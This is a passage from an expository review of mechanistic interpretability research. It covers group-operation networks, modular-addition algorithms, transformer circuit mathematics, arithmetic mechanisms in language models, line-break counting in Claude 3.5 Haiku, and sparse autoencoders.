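| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 3.7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The most striking result is in the last row, where using the absolute value reduced the loss by a factor of about five million. The absolute value computes in one step what a neuron and its partner compute together, so it should help a network that tests whether two numbers cancel. Stander's team argue that nothing in the matrix account predicts this improvement.

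They also explained why the logits matched the traces: a candidate's score depends on how many cosets it shares with the right answer. In the example with five objects, two shuffles share one coset for every object they put in the same place, and the trace counts those same objects. The match therefore could not distinguish their account from matrix multiplication, for which it had looked like good evidence.

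### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition itself raised a different problem. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same sums can use different algorithms. They call the Fourier algorithm of Nanda's team the *clock*, because it adds angles around a circle. The alternative, the *pizza*, is the averaging variant that Yip's team later analysed. It is named for the way the disc inside the circle is divided into slices. Each answer has two opposite slices, and the midpoint of the two inputs falls in one of the slices for their sum.

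The score for a candidate *c* in the pizza algorithm is

|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

The clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor is zero for opposite inputs, which explains the weak spot in the networks that Yip's team studied. On a twelve-hour dial, for example, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although they add up to 8 and 10.

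Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on a transformer whose attention they had held constant. They kept one circle of its number embeddings at a time and compared the resulting logits with each formula. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation and the clock formula for 75%. Someone who knew only the clock formula could easily have taken 75% for a rough but correct fit.

The algorithm a network learned depended on the training set-up. *The Clock and the Pizza* added a setting that blends ordinary attention with constant attention. Networks with mostly constant attention learned the pizza and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention to learn the clock. The paper suggests that extra width makes the MLP layer more capable but does little for attention, which supplies the multiplication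 in the clock.

Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms, using the clock at some frequencies and the pizza at others. Others used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left those networks unexplained.

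The clock and the pizza describe different networks, so they do not contradict each other as the two accounts of S5 do. They show that an explanation of one network may not hold for another, even when both learned from the same data and make no mistakes.

### Attempts at reconciliation

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) returned to S5 and found a structure that both earlier teams had missed. The structure is easiest to picture with three cards, as arrows from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners, one per card. The 2×2 matrices turn or flip the triangle onto itself, so they only shuffle the arrows. The matrices in the standard representation of S5 likewise shuffle five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions.

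Each neuron uses a pair of these arrows, **b** and **b′**, and a fixed direction **a** that all the neurons in a circuit share. Writing ρ(*x*) for the matrix of a shuffle *x*, its weights are, up to scaling:

- from the first input *x*: **b** · ρ(*x*)**a**
- from the second input *y*: −**a** · ρ(*y*)**b′**
- to each candidate answer *z*: −**b** · ρ(*z*)**b′**

The weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai's team found. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander's team found, because many shuffles move an arrow to the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that any function on the group with both properties must have this form. So each team had correctly described part of the individual neurons' weights, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai's team had not explained the ReLU step. Stander's team had not shown why the network's particular input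 values work, since many choices cancel in the right cases but also nearly cancel in the wrong ones.

The new account also explains which representations networks prefer. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of arrows. The standard representation has a set of five arrows and so needs 25 neurons, while the other representation of the same size needs at least ten arrows and 100 neurons.

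To compare the explanations, the team turned each into a program that uses a network's weights to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy, much as Yip's team had bounded the error. They ran these programs on 100 S5 networks. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them. The arrow explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 networks and about 0% for roughly half. On inspection, the weights of 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the arrow explanation, either because **a** varied between neurons or because some pairs of arrows were missing.

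A guarantee of 0% is weak evidence against an explanation because, as Wu's team acknowledges, the program may be too conservative. The team's stronger reason to doubt the earlier evidence is that tests that had seemed to confirm the coset account could give much the same results when it was false. All 100 networks had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, including those that nobody could fully explain. When the team repeated Stander's interventions on a network where the coset account could not be right, the results went in the same direction as Stander's.

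McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to unite the clock, pizza and coset explanations. They started from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets.

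This needs a modulus with factors other than 1 and itself, which primes such as 59 and 113 lack. The team therefore define an *approximate coset* as a run of numbers that are neighbours on a neuron's wave. At frequency 14 modulo 113, numbers 8 apart are neighbours, so 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 form an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to one of these sets, and the network combines several frequencies to find the one number that fits them all.

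They prove that if each neuron follows a single wave and the frequencies are random, the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For six frequencies at modulus 113, their formula gives at least a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of the top score. They checked the single-wave assumption on MLPs and transformers with up to four layers. The assumption held well in the first layer, but deeper transformer layers needed more complicated waves.

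McCracken and colleagues' theorem that neurons activate on approximate cosets is less informative than it sounds. They define an approximate coset as a run of neighbours, and any neuron that follows a wave is active on such a run. They say that this definition makes the proof simple. Their own experiments cover only modular addition. For permutation groups they rely on Stander's results, and they offer the extension to all groups as a conjecture.

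The most general proof came in June 2026, in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, where He, Wang and colleagues extended their work on modular addition to every finite group. They proved that, from almost any random start, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image (its complex conjugate) if that is different. The matrix that describes each neuron's weights also ends up with rank one, which is simpler than it needs to be. A 4×4 matrix of rank one can be specified by two lists of four numbers instead of 16 separate entries.

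The proof applies to a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU and trains on every pair, leaving no unseen pairs to test. The theorem concerns an approximate loss that is close to the real one while the logits are small, and training adjusts the directions of the weights before their overall scale. He and colleagues prove perfect accuracy only for groups in which order doesn't matter, with a further technical condition, and rely on experiments for other groups.

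These differences can affect what a network learns. In one experiment on shuffles of four objects, representations with larger matrices appeared more often. But in Chughtai's 50 runs on shuffles of five objects (S5), the representation with the largest matrices never appeared.

The theorem explains why each neuron specialises in one representation, which Stander's team had also noticed at the start of their project, but not how the networks use those representations. A rank-one matrix gives weights of the form **b** · ρ(*x*)**a**, as in Wu's account, but the theorem does not require **b** to be one of the vectors that the group permutes. Without that condition, the weights need not be constant on cosets.

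### One mechanism at different levels?

McCracken's team suggest that much of the disagreement came from comparing explanations at different levels. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For example, two programs can search a road network in the same order but store their lists differently. Similarly, the clock and the pizza could be two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm.

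This reply is partly right. Trace and shared cosets can be two descriptions of the same score, and Wu's arrows show how one set of weights can have both patterns. But Chughtai's team and Stander's team disagree about a single step at a single level. Chughtai's team claimed that the neurons multiply matrices, while Stander's team looked for this multiplication and reported that it wasn't there.

A more abstract description can also leave out information someone needs. The clock and pizza algorithms both narrow down the answer one frequency at a time, but only the pizza has trouble with inputs on opposite sides of the circle. An engineer who wants to know which sums are most likely to go wrong has to know which algorithm the network uses.

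A lack of mathematics was not the main obstacle either. Both teams that studied S5 knew representation theory, and Stander's team used the group version of the Fourier transform to analyse activations. Wu's team needed more of the same mathematics to find the arrows, but they discovered that their own account was incomplete when they tried to prove that it guaranteed the right answers and failed for about half of the networks.

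## Which mathematics carries over to large language models?

Fourier analysis and group theory suited the tasks those small networks had learned. Other mathematics describes the transformer itself, whatever it has learned, so it applies to large language models as well as toy ones.

### What an attention head does

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues worked out much of this mathematics on transformers with attention heads but no MLP layers. A head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, which act in pairs. The product of the query and key matrices is the *QK matrix*, which determines where the head attends. The product of the value and output matrices is the *OV matrix*, which determines what the head copies from there:

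score of position *j* for position *i* = **x**ᵢ · QK **x**ⱼ

output at position *i* = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ OV **x**ⱼ

Here **x**ᵢ is the residual stream at position *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is the proportion of attention that *i* gives to *j*. This form would be very inefficient to run, but it makes the weights easier to read.

In a one-layer model, the residual stream that the heads read comes straight from the lookup table of tokens, so a researcher can multiply the OV matrix by the lookup table on one side and the output table on the other. The result shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of any other. The same procedure turns the QK matrix into a table of which tokens attend to which.

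Together, the two tables describe *skip-trigrams*, which are patterns made up of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", a head may raise the logit for "nes", the next token in "Knesset". The tables also reveal mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because separate tables control where it attends and what it copies. Elhage's team often found such errors in the weights.

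With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database, because we know how it works but nobody can hold its contents in their head. They summarised each OV table using its *eigenvalues*, numbers that here indicate whether groups of tokens raise or lower their own logits. By this imperfect measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied tokens.

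### From layers to paths

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a two-layer model without MLP layers can be multiplied out like brackets in school algebra:

(1 + second-layer heads) × (1 + first-layer heads) = 1 + first-layer heads + second-layer heads + second-layer heads × first-layer heads

The 1 stands for information that passes a layer unchanged. Each term on the right is a set of paths from the input tokens to the logits. The direct path, which goes through no heads, can represent only which tokens tend to follow which others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through two heads moves information twice. For example, if each head copies from the previous token, the pair copies from two tokens back.

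This expansion holds the attention proportions fixed at the values the model computed for the text. But those proportions also depend on the input, and in the second layer they can depend on what first-layer heads have added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues expanded the attention scores in the same way to see how the layers interacted, which led them to *induction heads*.

An induction head continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose the text is "kettle blue seven river kettle", with one token per word. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it:

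| Position | Token | Information added by the first-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kettle | none |
| 2 | blue | the previous token was "kettle" |
| 3 | seven | the previous token was "blue" |
| 4 | river | the previous token was "seven" |
| 5 | kettle | the previous token was "river" |

At position 5, the current token is "kettle". The induction head, in the second layer, gives its highest score to position 2, because the token before it was also "kettle". It then copies the token at position 2, "blue", which raises the logit for "blue". A one-layer attention-only model can't do this, because the induction head needs information moved by a head in an earlier layer.

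The expansion contains a term for this route, in which a first-layer head changes what a second-layer head attends to. If the explanation is right, the QK part of this term should match each token with itself and the OV matrix should copy, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The induction heads ranked at the extreme on both measures. They also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of language doesn't help.

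The team later corrected a software error in their diagram of how the heads interact. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is more complicated than the table above suggests. But Elhage and colleagues report that large language models form many induction heads, which combine with a previous-token head in the same way. Discovering these heads required matrix multiplication and eigenvalues, which students learn in a first linear algebra course.

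### Why nobody can list all the paths

An attention-only model with *L* layers of *H* heads each has (1 + *H*)ᴸ paths, because at each layer a path either goes through one head or skips them all. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through two. An attention-only model with 96 layers, as many as GPT-3, and 96 heads per layer would have 97⁹⁶ paths, or about 5 × 10¹⁹⁰.

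Most of these paths may contribute very little. To test this, Elhage's team devised a way to remove all paths above a given length by running the model several times with fixed attention. In their two-layer model, removing all 144 two-head paths had only a small effect, but they warn that such paths may matter more in larger models. Even short paths soon become too numerous to manage. The 96-layer model would have 9,216 paths through one head, about 42 million through two and about 126 billion through three.

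MLP layers stop the expansion altogether. Multiplying out the brackets works only if applying an operation to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. ReLU doesn't have this property. Applied to 3 − 2, it gives 1, but applied to 3 and −2 separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. A neuron's output therefore can't be divided into one contribution per path.

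Researchers can still expand the paths that lead into and out of a neuron. For a neuron in the last MLP layer, a simple product of matrices gives its direct effect on every logit. But to follow a computation through a neuron, researchers have to know what it represents, and Elhage's team had little success with that. MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many heads exchange information with those layers, so this mathematics alone can explain less than the remaining third of the model.

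### Trigonometry in language models

The MLP layers are also where language models do most of their arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, which has six billion weights, answered 80.5% of the 10,000 possible problems correctly, Pythia-6.9B answered 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0%.

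After GPT-J's first layer, the Fourier transform of the number representations had clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and a roughly linear component. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described each number *a* by nine values: *a* itself, and a cosine and sine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. They call this combination a generalised helix because a circle stretched along a line is a helix.

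A model could use these periods to add 37 and 28. On the circle of period 10, it could rotate by 7/10 and then 8/10 of a turn, ending at 5/10, which gives a last digit of 5. On the circle of period 100, the rotations add up to 65/100 of a turn, which gives the last two digits, 65. The straight-line part can then distinguish 65 from 165. This is the clock algorithm from modular addition, with a line added because ordinary sums don't wrap around.

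Patching gave evidence that the models use this representation. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark started from a problem with the wrong first number and patched in the activation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34. They then patched in various simplified versions of the activation:

| Activation patched in | Rise in the correct logit |
|---|---|
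| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to shuffled numbers had no such effect. The helix fitted to unshuffled numbers outperformed the nine general directions on subtraction, but not on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 or solving a simple equation.

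GPT-J adds two numbers in three main stages. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Of the model's 448 heads, 20 account for about 84% of the heads' total effect. GPT-J could complete 80% of the problems with about 1% of its neurons. When fitted waves replaced the inputs to these neurons, it kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

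Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses the trigonometric addition formulas to combine two helices into one for the sum, but they could not isolate that calculation. They allow that the clock may be one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must also take an additional step to combine the digits.

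### Algorithm or rules of thumb?

Earlier work on some of the same models reached a different conclusion. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and the much larger Llama3-70B add, subtract, multiply and divide. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers, rather than a single algorithm.

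They first used patching to find the parts that matter. In Llama3-8B, a circuit of a few heads and most of the MLP layers recovered 96% of the full model's performance, as measured by the correct answer's logit. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. The team plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and compared the plot with a list of rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer lies between 150 and 180". They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule.

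For 226 − 68, several rules apply at once. One neuron responds because the answer is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, and all these small contributions add up to make 158 the most likely answer.

Ablation supported this account. When Nikankin's team removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fitted the rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the problem brought accuracy close to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons reduced accuracy much less.

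The two sets of measurements are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2. A neuron that responds to a range of answers could depend on both a slow wave and the linear part of the helix. Both teams found that a few heads bring the numbers to the last position and that a small share of MLP neurons do most of the remaining computation. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

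The rules could be how the network builds or reads the helix for the sum. In the modular-addition networks that Yip and colleagues analysed, crude contributions from single neurons similarly added up to the right score, and someone who looked at those neurons one at a time might also have called them a bag of heuristics. Yip's team could derive the formula for the total, but Kantamneni and Tegmark have no such derivation for GPT-J, so their claim that it runs the clock algorithm goes further than their evidence.

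The word "heuristics" is also open to doubt. Nikankin's team chose the rules by looking at plots, and counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60%. They acknowledge that with this method researchers may impose human categories on the model. A neuron that only roughly fits the rule "the answer lies between 150 and 180" may fit a wave better.

The conclusions still imply different things about mistakes. An exact algorithm should work on every problem in its range, but GPT-J gets almost a fifth of these small sums wrong. Nikankin's team compared problems that Llama3-8B got right with those it got wrong. On the failures, the rule-following neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, even though slightly more of them applied, so the failures did not come from a lack of applicable rules. The result fits a sum of imprecise contributions, which could come from separate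 rules or from a badly executed clock.

### Counting characters on a curve

Addition has a textbook method that researchers can look for. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) instead examines a task people seldom think of as mathematical. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, predicts where lines end in text with a fixed line width.

The model receives text as tokens, without being given the number of characters in each one. To predict a line break, it must count the characters since the last break, work out the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. In the main example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

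Gurnee's team re-wrapped a range of prose at line widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay close to a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of their variation. A curve with several bends is a compromise between giving each count its own dimension, which would use 150 dimensions, and putting all the counts on a straight line, which would leave neighbouring counts too close together or make the largest values enormous. A few Fourier components describe the curve almost as well as any other description of the same size.

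The curve also lets the model compare two counts, the current character count and the line width. On a simple circle, this could work like the scoring step of the Fourier algorithm, which gives its highest score when two points coincide. If an attention head rotates the point for the current count by a few steps, the score is highest when that count is a few characters short of the line width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but some of its heads do much the same. Their QK matrices rotate one count's curve relative to the other's, so these heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the end of the line is near. If the counts lay on a straight line, the comparison would only multiply the two numbers, and the product doesn't peak where they match.

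It takes several such heads with different offsets to measure the remaining space, because a single head gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary gave a true line break a higher score than another position 91% of the time.

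To test the account, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the part of the activation that represented the count with the average for a different count. Changing only those six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. Ablating them had a large effect only where a line break came next. They also found that some counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in files that list changes to code. When they put "@@" into the ordinary sentence, those heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the other 179 or so character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

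Haiku's method of counting characters looks much more like a rule of thumb. Heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Five of these heads predict the count quite well, and heads in the second layer refine the estimate. The resulting curve has a simple geometric description even though the network builds it from approximations, and the same could be true of the helix in arithmetic.

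Gurnee's team did not find this mechanism through mathematics. They first tried probes and patching, but they were looking for the wrong quantities in the wrong places, and their probes assumed that the count was represented along a straight line. They made progress only after an automated method divided the activations into features, ten of which responded to overlapping ranges of the count. They then used geometry to describe more simply what those features did together. They call the result proof that such structure exists, and say they have no general method for finding it.

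A follow-up, *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer to break lines and found that the counting curve formed as the model's predictions became accurate. Ablating the curve's dimensions had no effect early in training but did more harm as the curve took shape. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three models of two to nine billion weights, on four other tasks involving ordered quantities. They found curves where the quantity could be computed locally from the tokens. When the model had to combine information across positions or extract it from the meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The pattern is therefore not general even among ordered quantities, which suit this geometry best.

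### Frameworks that don't depend on a task

Two other theories are meant to describe trained networks without assuming what the networks have learned. Both use advanced mathematics, and researchers have applied them to models with billions of weights.

*Singular learning theory* studies how much a network's weights can change without making its predictions worse. Its central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, λ. The volume of nearby weight settings that raise a trained network's loss by at most ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε gets smaller, ignoring a slower-changing factor.

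Suppose a network has two weights, *u* and *v*. If the loss is *u*² + *v*², the allowed settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the loss. The allowed settings then form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A lower coefficient means the data constrain the weights less. *Patterning* (2026) explains that in the Bayesian version of the theory, the coefficient determines which of several algorithms with equal loss is favoured. This could be relevant to why some networks learn the clock and others the pizza.

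Nobody can measure this volume directly in a large model. The usual way to estimate it, described in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), is to sample many weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and multiply the average rise in loss by a scaling factor. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have used the coefficient and related measures on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used the same kind of sampling on a nine-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 trained to score answers, but measured *susceptibilities*, a related quantity that connects a model's data to its internal structure.

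Ji and colleagues tested what the coefficient reveals about a model's mechanisms using Pythia-1B, which has 144 attention heads and MLP layers in total. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of these parts as a circuit for closing nested brackets. They then ranked all 144 parts by their estimated coefficients and compared this ranking with the effects of ablation. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit.

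They also found that the usual sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. An estimate made this way may not describe the network near its trained weights at all. Even an accurate coefficient shows only how tightly the data constrain a part of the network, so researchers still need other experiments to learn what that part computes.

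*Computational mechanics* starts from the process that generates the data. Suppose a machine with three hidden states produces a sequence of symbols. The best predictor tracks the probability of each state given the symbols so far, and these probabilities make up its *belief state*. Each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where a corner means certainty about one state and the centre means that all three are equally likely. In earlier work, the activations of small transformers trained on such sequences had the same geometry as the belief states.

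Ordinary text is difficult because nobody knows what the hidden states are. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that formed triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and found 13 candidates. In five, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three random control groups passed this test.

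Only one of the five also gave good results when Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the text changed to match. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, though an automated judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in normal text. The score for changing the text was 0.42, against 0.36 for the best control group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, so we don't yet know whether belief states have this geometry in models trained on natural text.

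### How much of language has a compact description?

Line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a task can have a compact mathematical description even if it doesn't look mathematical. Gurnee's team suggest looking for more such cases among tasks that appear often in training and that models perform well. Researchers may have missed many of them because they chose tasks that interest people, or gave up when a linear probe failed.

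But the successes come from a narrow range of tasks involving numbers, positions or counts, where researchers can label every example correctly and know in advance which values are next to each other. Gurnee and colleagues say that the geometric approach becomes difficult for concepts without a parameter of this kind. Even in arithmetic, which should suit the approach especially well, the helix explains multiplication and division less well than addition, and nobody has isolated the central step in addition.

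A compact description doesn't have to use special mathematics. "Find the last place where this token appeared and copy what came next" describes an induction head well, and it covers any token in the vocabulary. Researchers needed linear algebra to find and test this rule, but they didn't need a theory of the text. Other behaviour may have equally simple descriptions in words.

Much of what a language model has learned is probably not compact in either sense. No formula gives "Knesset" from "Israel", or "Obama" from "Barack", because these are separate facts that a model has to store. A short account may explain how the model retrieves these facts, but a full explanation of its answers would still have to list them. Haiku's line-breaking prompt involves both kinds of explanation. The geometry accounts for whether "aluminum" fits on the line, but Gurnee's team had to rely on individual features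 to explain why the model expected that word.

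## Can the working parts of a large model be identified?

Gurnee's team explained why Haiku expected "aluminum" using features produced by a second network trained on the model's activations, rather than the model's neurons. Much of the field worked this way for several years, because researchers thought neurons mixed too many meanings to be worth labelling one by one. In 2026 several groups went back to the neurons and reported that most of them make sense. The dispute matters because an explanation of a model's behaviour needs parts that mean something, and the two approaches offer different parts.

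### Why a network might overlap its features

The argument for a second network starts from superposition. In the toy models of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, the whole calculation is

recovered features = ReLU(WᵀW**x** + **b**)

Here **x** lists how strongly each feature is present, W compresses the list into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands it again, and **b** adds a fixed offset to each reading.

Suppose five features are stored as arrows 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, and the arrows have a suitable length, the five readings before the offset are 1.45, 0.45, −1.17, −1.17 and 0.45. Subtracting 0.45 from each and applying ReLU gives exactly the right values, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the overlap causes no error here.

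If features 1 and 3 are both present, the same calculation gives 0, 0.45, 0, 0 and 0. Both features seem to be absent, and feature 2, which lies between them and is not present, seems to be partly present.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features independently has a 1% chance of being present, about 4.8% of inputs contain exactly one feature and only 0.1% contain two or more. A network that stored two features perfectly and dropped the other three would lose information on about 3% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would occur together and interfere with each other on 81% of inputs.

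Language seems to suit overlapping storage, because most things a model can represent are absent from most sentences. Large models also have much more room than this example, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions could therefore hold a vast number of features with little interference between any two.

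The toy models show that training can produce superposition in a network designed to need it, but not whether language models use it too. Polysemantic neurons are not sufficient evidence that they do, because, as the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, such neurons can have other causes. For instance, two features could lie in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the directions of two neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though two neurons are enough to represent two features without superposition.

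### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and not neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of them, often called a dictionary. Its first half turns an activation vector **x** into a list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative. Its second half multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, **x̂**. In the original form, training minimises

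‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains three directions: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 1, some possible descriptions score as follows:

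| Description | Squared error | Total strength | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × A + 4 × B | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 5 × C | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.5 × C | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The penalty favours using one feature over two, so if activations often point in direction C, training will tend to add C to the dictionary without labelled examples. The penalty also makes the best strength slightly too low, as the last row shows. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a *TopK* autoencoder, which drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* features with the highest scores.

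The dictionary's features come without labels, so researchers or another AI model look at the texts on which each feature is active and guess what it represents. The method therefore produces a list of hypotheses about the model's parts.

### The dictionaries of 2024

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at one middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

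Many of the features were very specific. One was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the team held this feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature is related to the bridge and that the model uses it.

But the list was far from complete. Sonnet could name every London borough, while the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the entries in that dictionary were never active. A larger dictionary might have features for the missing boroughs, but nobody knows how many features a full list would contain.

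Gao's team, who trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens of activations, measured the gap differently. On a common scale where deleting the activations entirely counts as 0%, the dictionary preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. However, that same result only matched a model trained with a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

These figures differ so much because deleting a whole layer's activations does so much damage that almost anything looks good by comparison. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq added that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a good model take the most compute. Gao basically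 agreed, and said that the usual measure gives misleadingly large numbers. He also wanted to judge features by whether researchers can explain when each one is active.

The estimate covers one autoencoder at one layer. Following a computation through the model requires autoencoders at many layers, and their errors may add up.

### Trouble in use

A dictionary might leave out much of the model and still be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training examples.

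A linear probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the reason is apparently that the autoencoder discarded some of the information about harmful intent. The team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions, and although this probe could use any direction, it still did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations.

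The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the probe learns from labelled examples of what it is supposed to find, whereas the dictionary is learned without labels. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't train a probe, but might still find something by browsing features. However, DeepMind's team had hoped that features would capture the model's own concepts and so work better in unfamiliar situations, and they did not work better. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. By December 2025, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* was describing a wider shift away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards solving particular safety problems directly.

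Chris Potts, a Stanford researcher, makes similar complaints in *Methodological disaster zone*, his notes to a rap about the field. He notes that sparse autoencoders performed poorly against even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and controlling concepts in language models. He also says that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science.

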